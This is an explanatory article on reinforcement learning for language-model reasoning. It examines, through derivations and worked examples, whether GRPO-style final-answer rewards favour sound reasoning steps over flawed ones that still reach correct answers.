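# Do Final-Answer Rewards Credit Correct Reasoning Steps in Expectation?

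## What does it mean for a final-answer reward to credit a reasoning step?

Large language models that solve mathematics or programming problems usually write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program grades each attempt, and an update to the model's parameters makes the better-graded attempts more likely. Often the grade depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This is called a final-answer reward, or outcome reward. Unless stated otherwise, the reward here is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

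A final-answer reward grades only the answer, not the reasoning steps that lead to it. One argument holds that grading the steps is unnecessary, because sound reasoning reaches correct answers more often than unsound reasoning and so receives more reward on average. To judge this argument, we need to know how a reward at the end of a text affects a sentence in the middle of it.

### From one grade to thousands of tokens

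Training starts from a question and a policy. The policy is the model viewed as a probability distribution. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program samples several complete responses to the same question, and each response, including its reasoning and final answer, is one rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI, describes a run with 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long for most of the training. The reward in that run depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Nothing constrained the reasoning. For mathematics, a rule compared the boxed answer with the known one. For programming problems, a checker ran the code against test cases. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke &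 Why*, distinguishes this kind of training from preference tuning by how responses are scored. Preference tuning uses a learned model of human taste, whereas this training uses a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

The grades then have to become a change in the model. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second model to estimate how well a response is going at each token. GRPO drops that second model and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If a rollout has reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean m and standard deviation s, its advantage is

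A = (r − m) / s

The update follows the policy gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward. To estimate this direction from the sampled rollouts, the program computes the gradient of the log-probability of each rollout's whole text and multiplies it by A. That log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens, each conditioned on the text before it, so the same A multiplies every term. A positive A pushes up the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative A pushes them all down. The full method also limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the objective in a single update, and it penalises drift from a fixed model called the reference policy.

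When rewards are 1 and 0 and a share p of the group is correct, the formula gives each correct rollout √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong one −√(p/(1 − p)). If one of 16 rollouts is correct, it gets about 3.9 and each of the other 15 gets about −0.26. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal. Scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 doesn't change these results, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward scale.

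### A wrong step with full marks

Take the question "How many diagonals does a pentagon have?" The answer is 5. Here is an invented group of four rollouts.

| Rollout | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two diagonals end at each of the five corners, so the diagonals have 10 ends. Each diagonal has two ends, so there are 5. | 5 | 1 | +1 |
| B | A polygon has as many diagonals as sides. A pentagon has five sides, so there are 5. | 5 | 1 | +1 |
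| C | Two diagonals end at each of the five corners, so the diagonals have 10 ends. So there are 10. | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| D | Two diagonals end at each of the five corners, so the diagonals have 10 ends. Adding the five sides gives 15. | 15 | 0 | −1 |

The first sentence of rollout B is false. A square has four sides but two diagonals, and the pentagon is the only polygon with equal numbers of each. The final answer of 5 is still correct, so the checker returns a 1, and the update raises the probability of the false sentence with the same multiplier that it applies to the correct working in A. Rollouts C and D both open with a correct observation and then make a mistake, and the update lowers the probability of the observation along with that of the mistake.

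A step is sound if it follows validly from the question and the steps before it, and flawed otherwise. The second sentence of B is therefore sound, because it follows from the false one before it. Annotation schemes handle such cases differently. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake, then counted that step and every later one as incorrect. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gave its step-scoring model no labels after the first incorrect step. Under both schemes, B contains a flaw and ends in the right answer. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a rollout with a correct final answer and at least one logically invalid step a flawed positive.

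Here, the grade covers only the final answer, and the checker is always right about it. This rules out wrong reference answers, correct answers rejected for their formatting, and broken programs that pass a thin set of tests. These problems occur in practice, but they are grading errors. In rollout B, the grade is correct but the reasoning is flawed. Lightman and colleagues call such solutions "false positives" and say that the automatic grader misgrades them, which is fair if the grade is supposed to cover the reasoning.

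One remedy is to grade the steps as well. The literature calls this process supervision, feedback on each reasoning step, as against outcome supervision, feedback on the final result alone. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, put the difference in terms of data: a process-supervised record lists a reward after every step, while an outcome-supervised record gives only the total at the end. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO too. A separate model scores each step, the program normalises the scores across the group, and each token receives the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. Two tokens in the same rollout can then receive different multipliers. (Lightman and colleagues use the two terms for the feedback that a reward model gets, and do no reinforcement learning on the model that writes the solutions, so their "process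 supervision" is one remove away from the sense used here.)

Step grades are expensive when people have to supply them, which gives the argument for doing without them much of its appeal.

### Sound, valuable, reinforced

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each step contributed to a result. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, Zhang (2026) warns against combining predictive value, plausibility and causal contribution into one unspecified quantity called "credit". It helps to distinguish three properties of a reasoning step: whether it is sound, whether it raises the chance of a correct answer, and whether training makes the model more likely to produce it.

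Whether a step is sound depends only on the step, the question and the preceding text, not on which model wrote the step or what the model will write next.

The chance of a correct answer depends on the question and the reasoning so far, which together form a prefix. The step value is the probability that the current policy, having taken a given step from that prefix, ends in a correct answer. Reinforcement-learning texts call it the Q-function. The prefix's value is the average of the step values over all the steps the policy might take next, weighted by how often it takes them. The advantage of a step is its value minus that average. This differs from the GRPO advantage above, which the program computes from a handful of samples and which applies to a whole rollout.

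Suppose the four rollouts are exactly representative. The policy opens with the false rule about polygons a quarter of the time and then always answers 5, which is correct, so that opening has a value of 1. It opens with the sound count of diagonal ends three quarters of the time and then answers correctly in one case out of three, so that opening has a value of 1/3. The average is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2, which gives the false opening an advantage of +1/2 and the sound one an advantage of −1/6. On this question, this policy is more likely to answer correctly after the false opening. If the question were about a hexagon, the same rule would lead to 6 instead of 9 and the value of that opening would drop to zero, even though the rule is equally false in both cases.

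A valid step can also have little value because it doesn't help reach the answer. Lightman and colleagues allowed for this by letting annotators mark a step as neutral when it was technically valid but a poor suggestion.

Finally, reinforcement describes how the update changes a step's probability. In a single rollout, this depends only on the final answer. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, point out that steps that played no part in reaching the solution can therefore gain probability, while correct steps that precede a later mistake can lose it. Averaged over many rollouts, reinforcement also depends on what else the policy might have done. A step that the policy already takes every time has an advantage of zero, however valuable it is, because there is no alternative to compare it with. A step that the policy never samples gets no direct reward.

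The field's vocabulary makes it easy to confuse these properties. Uesato and colleagues' instructions define a major mistake as a step that states something incorrect, or one after which the correct solution is out of reach unless the model undoes it. The first half concerns soundness, and the second is closer to value. The term process reward model (PRM) is also ambiguous. It generally means a model or rule that scores each reasoning step. Lightman and colleagues train theirs on human judgments of whether each step is correct, while Yang and colleagues use the name for a step-level value function, which estimates how likely the solution is to succeed from there. A perfect PRM of the first kind would give the false polygon rule a low score, but a perfect PRM of the second kind would give it a score of 1 on the pentagon question. An implicit PRM needs no step labels. It is a model trained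 only on outcome labels, and a step's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability this model gives the step to the probability the reference policy gives it. It is not clear from the name which property this score tracks.

### Two premises and a conclusion

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a final reward covers many earlier steps without identifying the one that made the attempt succeed or fail, and lists common responses to the difficulty. One is to train a process reward model. Another is to keep the outcome reward and rely on many samples. The case for relying on many samples goes like this:

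1. Averaged over rollouts, the update from final-answer rewards equals an update that weights each step by its value.
2. Sound steps have higher values than flawed ones.
3. Therefore training on final-answer rewards favours sound steps: it makes them more likely, at the expense of flawed ones.

The pentagon group illustrates premise 1. The sound opening occurs in A, C and D, with multipliers of +1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3. The flawed opening occurs once, with a multiplier of +1. These averages equal the step advantages, −1/6 and +1/2, divided by the group's standard deviation of 1/2. So giving every step in a rollout the same multiplier looks careless in any one case, but it sorts steps by their advantage when averaged over enough cases. The general proof is a short calculation with expectations.

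The reward sorts steps by value, though, and soundness is not part of premise 1. Premise 2 has to connect value to soundness, and algebra can't establish it because it is an empirical claim about particular models on particular questions. The pentagon group is a counterexample to premise 2. Defenders can reasonably reply that training sets contain many questions, and that a rule that works for one polygon will fail on the rest.

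Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, give a prominent version of the argument. They work with whole chains of thought instead of single steps. Each chain has one indicator for whether its reasoning is correct and another for whether its answer is correct, and the reward equals the second. They assume that a correct chain is more likely than an incorrect one to yield a correct answer, and conclude that GRPO raises the probability of correct chains. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in some cases, and that training could then reinforce incorrect chains. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that check other solutions. It argues that a rollout that judges the individual steps accurately is more likely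 to reach the right overall verdict, and so receives a higher advantage.

Even if both premises hold, the strength of the conclusion depends on what "favours" means. It could mean only that sound reasoning becomes more common than it was, or it could mean that flawed reasoning disappears. Much of the disagreement about final-answer rewards arises because some people defend the weaker claim and others take them to be defending the stronger one.

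An invented example shows how far apart the two are. Suppose that before training, 20% of rollouts are sound throughout and correct, 10% are flawed positives, and 70% end in a wrong answer. After training, the shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. Accuracy has risen from 30% to 90% and sound reasoning has tripled, so the weak conclusion holds. But flawed positives have also tripled, so a third of correct answers rest on a flawed step, the same share as before training.

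The reward does not directly penalize that remaining third. A flawed positive and a fully sound rollout both score 1, so a flawed step becomes less likely only to the extent that it leads to wrong answers. Once every rollout in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero, and the flawed steps that led to some of those answers stay as likely as they were. The strong conclusion would hold only if flawed steps kept causing wrong answers on the training questions until no flawed steps were left.

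## Why does a final-answer gradient equal a gradient from step values?

On average, weighting every step of a rollout by the same final reward gives the same update as weighting each step by its own value. This is premise 1 of the argument, and its proof assumes only that the policy generates text from left to right and samples each step from a probability distribution.

### From the expected reward to step values

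Call the steps of a rollout a₁, a₂ and so on, and write xₜ for the prefix before step aₜ, so that x₁ is the question alone. The policy takes step aₜ with probability π(aₜ | xₜ), which depends on the model's parameters. The probability π(y) of a whole rollout y is the product of its step probabilities. Training tries to raise the expected reward,

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

where the sum runs over every rollout that the policy could write and r(y) is 1 or 0. The policy gradient, ∇J, is the list of derivatives of J with respect to each parameter. The checker's verdict on a given text doesn't depend on the parameters, so only π(y) needs differentiating:

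∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

There are far too many possible texts to add up, and sampling can't yet replace the sum, because the sum is not an average over rollouts. The log-derivative trick turns it into one. The derivative of log π(y) is ∇π(y)/π(y), so ∇π(y) equals π(y) ∇log π(y). Substituting gives

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = E[ r ∇log π(y) ]

where E is the average over rollouts sampled from the policy. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this becomes

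∇J = E[ Σₜ r ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) ]

This is the outcome form of the gradient, in which every step in a rollout has the same multiplier, r.

To reach step values, take the term for a single position t and sort all possible rollouts into groups that share both the prefix xₜ and the step aₜ. Within a group, ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) is the same for every rollout, because it depends only on the prefix and the step. The reward varies, since the rollouts continue differently. Since r is 1 or 0, its average within the group is the share of correct answers, which is the step value Q(xₜ, aₜ). Replacing r by Q therefore leaves the group's average contribution as it was. Doing this for every group and every position gives

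∇J = E[ Σₜ Q(xₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) ]

Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with all the rewards that follow it. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) describes the outcome-only case, where every reward before the last is zero. Without a discount for delay, the rewards that follow any step then add up to the final reward, r, so r can replace all the step values.

The proof holds for steps of any size. *Back to the Definition* (2026) points out that an action can be a token, a reasoning step or the whole response, and that GRPO treats the whole response as one action. In that case nothing is generated after the action, so its value is the reward.

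The result is much older than language models. Williams introduced a family of update rules called REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (1992). One version covers a network that acts over several time steps and receives one reward at the end. Williams treated each time step as a separate copy of the network with the same weights, added up the copies' gradients, and proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. A language model also uses the same parameters at every token. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes the connection explicit for a binary final-answer reward and recovers REINFORCE.

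The version with values is the policy gradient theorem of Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. They prove it differently, starting from the value of a prefix, which is the sum of π(a | x) Q(x, a) over the possible steps. Differentiating this sum gives one term for the change in the step probabilities and another for the change in the values that follow. The second term contains the gradients of the values of prefixes one step longer, so repeating the differentiation to the end of the text gives the sum above. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) write out the version with values, using the prefix as the state, in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. Sutton and colleagues stress that the formula has no term for how a change in the policy alters which states it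 reaches. A parameter change does alter which prefixes the policy reaches, but the terms for the steps leading to those prefixes already account for this.

### Why subtracting a baseline changes nothing

Step values are probabilities, so they are never negative. In the value form, the gradient pushes up the probability of every sampled step with a chance of success, and a good step gains on a bad one only because its push is larger. Subtracting a baseline makes this comparison explicit.

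Let b(xₜ) be any number that depends on the prefix but not on the step taken from it. Its average contribution at that prefix is

Σ π(a | xₜ) b(xₜ) ∇log π(a | xₜ) = b(xₜ) Σ ∇π(a | xₜ) = b(xₜ) ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over the possible steps. The first equality uses the log-derivative trick in reverse. The second holds because the probabilities of all possible steps add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, and the derivative of a constant is zero. Choosing the prefix's own value V(xₜ) as the baseline turns each step value into an advantage, A = Q − V:

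∇J = E[ Σₜ A(xₜ, aₜ) ∇log π(aₜ | xₜ) ]

The baseline b must not depend on the step, because otherwise we could subtract Q itself and the gradient would vanish. Williams required a baseline that is independent of everything the network outputs during the episode, such as a running average of past rewards. Sutton and colleagues allow any function of the state. In a language model, the state includes the steps the model has already written, so their version permits a different baseline at every prefix. The choice among these baselines doesn't change the average gradient estimate, but it can greatly affect how much individual estimates vary.

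Adding a policy's own advantages as step rewards therefore doesn't change the direction of its expected gradient. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers an objective that adds α times each step's advantage to the outcome reward. If the advantage comes from the policy in training, the multiplier becomes Q + αA. By the baseline argument, Q and A give the same expected gradient, so the new gradient is 1 + α times the old one. Step-by-step feedback can change the direction only if it contains something other than the current policy's chance of success, such as a person's judgment of validity or the success rate of a different model.

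### One choice, computed two ways

Suppose a policy begins its answer with either a sound step or a flawed one, each with probability 0.5. It then reaches the correct answer with probability 0.8 after the sound step and 0.3 after the flawed step. We want the gradient on the sound step's logit, which is the score the network gives that step before converting scores into probabilities. Raising this logit changes the log-probability of the sound step at a rate of 1 − p and that of the flawed step at a rate of −p, where p is the probability of the sound step. Here p is 0.5, so the rates are +0.5 and −0.5.

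Computed from outcomes, the gradient is an average over four kinds of rollout.

| First step | Final answer | Probability | Reward | Gradient of log-probability | Product of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Correct | 0.40 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.200 |
| Sound | Wrong | 0.10 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Flawed | Correct | 0.15 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.075 |
| Flawed | Wrong | 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

The products add up to +0.125. The third row shows that flawed positives push this total in the wrong direction, but they are too few to outweigh the sound successes.

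Advantages give the same gradient. The value of the question is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55, so the sound step has an advantage of +0.25 and the flawed step has an advantage of −0.25. Each step contributes 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0625, since the two minus signs for the flawed step cancel, and the total is again +0.125.

Ordinary calculus gives the same answer. The expected reward is 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p), which rises by 0.5 for each unit of p, and p rises by p(1 − p) = 0.25 for each unit of the logit. In general, the gradient on the sound step's logit is

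p(1 − p) × (value of the sound step − value of the flawed step)

With a learning rate of 1, one exact update would raise the sound step's probability from 50% to about 56%.

Soundness affects this result only through the two steps' values, which can change even if the steps themselves don't. For example, the policy might become good at noticing and repairing the flaw later, so that its chance of success after the flawed step is also 0.8. Or the flawed step might lead it to write down a remembered answer that is correct 95% of the time.

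| What follows the flawed step | Value of sound step | Value of flawed step | Advantage of sound step | Gradient on sound step's logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usually a wrong answer | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.125 |
| Self-correction | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| A recalled answer | 0.8 | 0.95 | −0.075 | −0.0375 |

The outcome calculation also matches the step-value calculation in the new cases. With self-correction, sound and flawed successes each make up 0.40 of rollouts, so their contributions of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel. With recall, flawed successes make up 0.475 of rollouts, and the sum is +0.2 − 0.2375 = −0.0375. The identity holds in all three cases, but training makes the sound step more common on average only when the flawed step usually leads to a wrong answer. With self-correction it makes neither step more common on average, and with recall it makes the flawed step more common.

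The gradient on a sound step's logit can also be negative because the step's value is lower than the flawed step's. If the sound step starts a valid but difficult method that the policy finishes only 10% of the time, while the flawed step leads to a correct answer 30% of the time, the gradient is 0.25 × (0.1 − 0.3) = −0.05.

Training averages over many questions, which can favor sound steps. Suppose one logit governs the same choice on ten questions, and the flawed step leads to a recalled answer on one of them and usually to a wrong answer on the other nine. The average gradient is 0.9 × 0.125 − 0.1 × 0.0375, or about +0.109. Recall questions would have to make up more than 77% of the set for the flawed step to gain. This result depends on the policy treating all ten questions alike. If it can tell them apart, it can get a higher expected reward by learning the sound step on nine and the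 flawed step on the tenth.

### Value is not validity

Researchers who estimate step values to label training data have found that a step's value can differ from its soundness. They usually have a model complete the solution many times from a given step and count the correct answers. *GenPRM* (2025) reports that on hard problems the completing model may fail even when the step is correct, so the step gets a low score. *SCAN* (2025) describes such scores as estimates of the completing model's potential to reach the right answer, which differs from the step's correctness because the model makes its own mistakes.

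*SCAN* treats the difference as noise to remove, whereas Setlur and colleagues regard value as the better target. They argue that step rewards are meant to produce more correct final answers, and that a model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach one. That is reasonable if only the answer matters, but it means giving up the claim that the reward favours sound steps as such. They also describe the equivalent of the self-correction case, in which a strong model can finish the solution from either a correct or an incorrect step. Both steps then have an advantage of zero, so the model's success rate no longer distinguishes them.

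The title of the paper by He and colleagues suggests a way around this, but their theorem doesn't cover final-answer rewards when the token rewards stand for soundness. They prove that a reward on the whole response is enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient that "true, unknown token-level rewards" would produce, provided that the response's reward equals the sum of the token rewards, with any discount applied. In the pentagon group, a point for each sound sentence would give rollout A two points and rollout B one, but the checker gives each of them 1. He and colleagues do allow a response-level score that includes the correctness of intermediate steps, but then something has to assess those steps.

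### What the equality covers

The step values in the identity are those of the current policy, even if a better reasoner could succeed more often from the same steps. If the model almost never solves the problem from any step, all its step values are close to zero, and so are the advantages.

The average also weights each prefix by how often the policy reaches it. If the choice between the sound and the flawed step arose in one rollout in a hundred, instead of at the start of every rollout, it would contribute 0.00125 to the gradient instead of 0.125.

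The equality holds only on average. A particular batch of rollouts can move the policy in the wrong direction, and such errors can become permanent. Williams noted that learning has some probability of settling on the worse of two actions even when the expected update always favors the better one. Practical algorithms also change the estimator. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) discusses how GRPO and two related methods deviate from the theorem, but Sullivan and Koller (2026) show in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO still credits a prefix shared by several rollouts with their mean reward.

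### Credit can change sign during training

Each update changes the policy, which changes the probability of success after every step. The identity still holds at the new parameters, but the step values are different, so a step that became more likely early in training can become less likely later, even though its validity hasn't changed.

The example shows how this can happen. Suppose that after the flawed first step the policy can either continue from the flaw, which gives a correct answer 15% of the time, or abandon the working and write an answer from memory, which is correct 95% of the time. At first it chooses recall 3/16 of the time. The flawed step then has a value of 3/16 × 0.95 + 13/16 × 0.15 = 0.3, as before, and the gradient on the sound step's logit is +0.125. But because recall is correct more often than continuing from the flaw, the same reward also makes recall more likely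 after the flawed step. The gradient on the logit for recall is 0.5 × 3/16 × 13/16 × (0.95 − 0.15), or about +0.061, where 0.5 is the share of rollouts that reach this choice.

As recall becomes more common, the flawed first step becomes more valuable. Once the policy falls back on memory in 13 out of 16 cases, the flawed step's value is 0.8 and the sound step no longer has an advantage. If training follows the exact gradient in very small updates, with separate logits for the two choices and everything else fixed, the share of rollouts that begin with the sound step rises from 50% to about 97%. At that point the flawed step's value passes 0.8, the gradient on the sound step's logit turns negative, and the share slowly falls towards zero.

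The result depends on keeping the sound step's value at 0.8. Training would normally also improve the reasoning that follows the sound step, and if that raised that step's value above 0.95, the flawed step could never overtake it.

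## Does the equality survive in training as it is practised?

The equality concerns an average over everything the current policy might write. In practice, training samples only a few rollouts per question, which makes credit noisy but does not change its average direction. The update rule also differs from the one in the proof, and some of the differences do change that direction. Dividing by the group's standard deviation does not change the sign of a step's expected credit on any single question, but clipping or dividing by length can reverse it.

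### What a group of rollouts reveals about a step

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO carries some information about individual steps, even though it gives every token in a rollout the same multiplier. Suppose several rollouts in a group begin with the same tokens. At each of those tokens, the gradient of the log-probability is the same in all of these rollouts, because the token and the text before it are the same. Adding up the updates therefore multiplies that gradient by the sum of the rollouts' advantages, which equals their mean advantage times the number of rollouts. Scoring the shared tokens by the mean reward of the rollouts that share them would give the same total update.

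Their toy group has six rollouts, in which each letter stands for a token. JKLM earns a reward of 1, JKLNQST and JKLNQU earn 0, and the other three rollouts, which begin differently, earn 0.5 each. The group's mean is 0.42 and its standard deviation is 0.38 (dividing by five instead of six).

| Tokens | Rollouts sharing them | Mean reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| JKL | 3 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
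| M | 1 | 1 | +1.55 |
| NQ | 2 | 0 | −1.11 |
| ST | 1 | 0 | −1.11 |
| U | 1 | 0 | −1.11 |

The three rollouts that start with JKL have advantages of +1.55, −1.11 and −1.11. These add up to about −0.66, an average of −0.22, so the update makes JKL less likely even though the best rollout in the group starts with it.

The theorem requires a token-level loss, which sums the terms for all the tokens in the group and divides by the total number of tokens, instead of first averaging each rollout over its own length. It also requires that training make only one update per batch, so that the policy that generated the rollouts is still the current one and clipping has no effect.

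The theorem regroups information already in the outcome rewards. It sorts a small sample of rollouts by prefix and step, as the proof of the identity did for all possible rollouts. A token that occurs in only one rollout still receives the score of the whole rollout. The overlap must also be exact, so two rollouts that make the same inference in different words, or after different openings, are not grouped together.

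To see how much overlap occurs in practice, Sullivan and Koller trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics questions. With six rollouts per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups contained a prefix that some but not all of the rollouts shared. With 36 per group, all 1,100 did. Two rollouts can meet this condition by agreeing on just one token more than the rest of the group, so the share of a rollout's tokens that lie in shared prefixes is more informative. That share rose steeply as accuracy on held-out questions levelled off. Step-level credit was therefore most extensive late in training, probably because the policy's choices had narrowed by then.

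Sullivan and Koller also identify what they call a flaw in GRPO. A step's effect on the update is multiplied by the number of rollouts that share it. A common step with above-average reward therefore makes alternatives less likely, and a common prefix with below-average reward makes its best continuation less likely, as JKL does with M. Their correction, λ-GRPO, divides each token's term by the number of rollouts that share it. But the policy gradient weights a step by how often the policy takes it, and JKL does earn less than average under the current policy. λ-GRPO removes this weighting, so its expected update is no longer the gradient of expected reward, though it could still be a better way to search.

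The first test compared λ-GRPO with GRPO on an artificial task in which GPT-2-small, an early language model, chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, other paths with the same first one or two moves earned a negative reward, and the rest earned 0.7. λ-GRPO settled on the best path more often than GRPO in all six configurations. In one configuration, λ-GRPO took that path 75% of the time near the end of training, while GRPO never did.

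On five mathematics benchmarks, λ-GRPO beat GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons. Without a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the Qwen model's average accuracy was 55.8% with λ-GRPO and 48.4% with GRPO. With the penalty, the averages were 57.4% and 53.9%. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored higher with λ-GRPO when there was no penalty (10.0% against 8.4%), but slightly lower when there was one (9.7% against 10.0%). The size of the benefit is unclear because each setting had a single training run and the Qwen scores on one of the benchmarks are uncertain by about 9 percentage points.

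### How many rollouts does it take to compare two steps?

Suppose n rollouts pass through each of two steps, whose true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The difference between the observed success rates has a standard error, or typical sampling error, of

√( [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n )

For the true gap to be at least two standard errors, n must be at least

4 [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

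With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, this is 4 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.25, or about 6. With rates of 0.51 and 0.49, it is 4 × 0.4998 / 0.0004, or about 5,000.

| Success rates | Gap | Rollouts needed through each step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 48 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.1 | 198 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.02 | about 5,000 |

If a group of 16 splits evenly between the last pair of steps, the better step leads to more correct answers 43% of the time, the worse step does so 37% of the time, and they tie 20% of the time.

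Most gaps seem to be small. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimated the chance of success before and after each step in solutions to competition mathematics problems, and found that most steps barely changed it. Its training runs sampled 64 rollouts per question in total, far fewer than the 10,000 needed in the last row of the table.

Training can still favor the better step without first identifying it. With a small learning rate, the expected part of the updates adds up in proportion to the number of rollouts, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. The better step can therefore become more likely gradually, especially if the same kind of choice recurs across many questions and the model generalizes across them. But step values also change as the policy changes, so a small advantage may disappear or reverse before enough evidence has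 accumulated.

### Fresh rollouts from the middle of a solution

Measuring step values directly is one way to reduce the noise. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second model, the value network, to predict the chance of success from each prefix. VinePPO replaces this network with extra rollouts. The program cuts each solution into steps, feeds the text up to each boundary back into the current policy, and samples nine continuations by default. The share that reach the correct answer is the estimated value of that prefix. A step's advantage is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. The program discards the continuations after scoring them and trains only on the original rollouts.

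Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO, GRPO and other methods on two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, and two sets of mathematics problems. VinePPO had the highest test accuracy throughout. On the competition problems, each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the smaller model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time on the smaller model, and in about a third of the updates and two thirds of the time on the larger one. Raising the number of continuations from one to three and then to nine improved accuracy each time.

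They then tested the value network against reference values estimated from 256 rollouts per prefix, with a standard error of at most about 0.03. The network's predictions explained 70–90% of the variance in the prefixes' success rates, which is good by the usual measure. But when they sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix, the network picked out the one with the highest value little better than chance for most of training. It could distinguish easy prefixes from hard ones, but it could not reliably rank the next steps from a given prefix, as credit assignment requires.

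This failure doesn't break the equality. In these PPO runs, each token's multiplier was the final reward minus the network's prediction for the prefix. The prediction depends only on the prefix, so it is a baseline, and even a poor baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged. Before clipping takes effect, the average gradients of PPO and VinePPO therefore point in the same direction, and VinePPO's gains most likely come from lower noise. Zhang cautions that restarting from text may not reproduce the model's original internal state exactly, so the estimates are unbiased only for the restarted process.

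In two of the worked examples from Kazemnejad and colleagues, the measured advantages agree with the soundness of the steps, but in a third they do not. In the first, the model has to find g(4) from formulas for f(x) and g(f(x)), and it wrongly sets x to 4 instead of setting f(x) to 4. That step has an advantage of −0.6. In the second, two steps that complete a square have advantages of +0.2 and +0.5. In the third, the model adds 2 to a fraction with denominator 7. Correctly rewriting 2 as 14/7 has an advantage of −0.3, and the routine addition after it has +0.4, though Kazemnejad and colleagues say that neither step is meaningfully wrong or insightful. If these figures come from nine continuations per boundary, they may partly be noise, since the standard error of such a difference can reach 0.24. They could also reflect a real drop in this policy's chance of reaching the correct answer,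 in which case the identity implies that a sound step receives negative credit.

Later work tries to use the extra rollouts more selectively. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a judge to pick a segment that may have been decisive, then compares fresh rollouts from just before and just after it. The judge only selects the segment, and the credit comes from the rollouts' final outcomes. The estimate is unbiased for the chosen segment if carrying out that segment involves no further randomness.

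Other methods use signals from inside the model. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) splits the reasoning where the model is uncertain about the next token, scores each segment by how much it changes the model's confidence, and adds the score to the outcome advantage. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes related methods that shift credit towards certain tokens based on attention patterns, confidence or entropy (how spread out the next-token probabilities are). These signals may be useful, but they aren't estimates of the policy's success rate, so the identity doesn't guarantee that the adjusted update still points along the gradient of expected reward.

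### Rules that change the average

The remaining departures come from the update formula itself, and more rollouts don't remove them.

| Rule | Sign of a step's expected credit on one question | Size of the credit | Weight of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the group's standard deviation | Unchanged | Scaled equally for every step | Higher for very easy and very hard questions |
| Dividing by each rollout's length | Can reverse | Smaller in long rollouts | Lower if rollouts are long |
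| Clipping over repeated updates | Can reverse after the first update | Reduced as probabilities move | No direct effect |

GRPO's baseline also departs from the proof's conditions, which require a baseline that doesn't depend on the step. The group mean includes the reward of the rollout being scored, so Kazemnejad and colleagues describe GRPO's gradient as biased. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the effect is harmless. Subtracting the group mean gives exactly (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other rollouts, where G is the group size. With 16 rollouts, every push is 15/16 as large as it would otherwise be.

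**The standard deviation.** If k of the G rollouts are correct, Bay and Yearick show that the update for the question is

σ (s₊ − s₋), with σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

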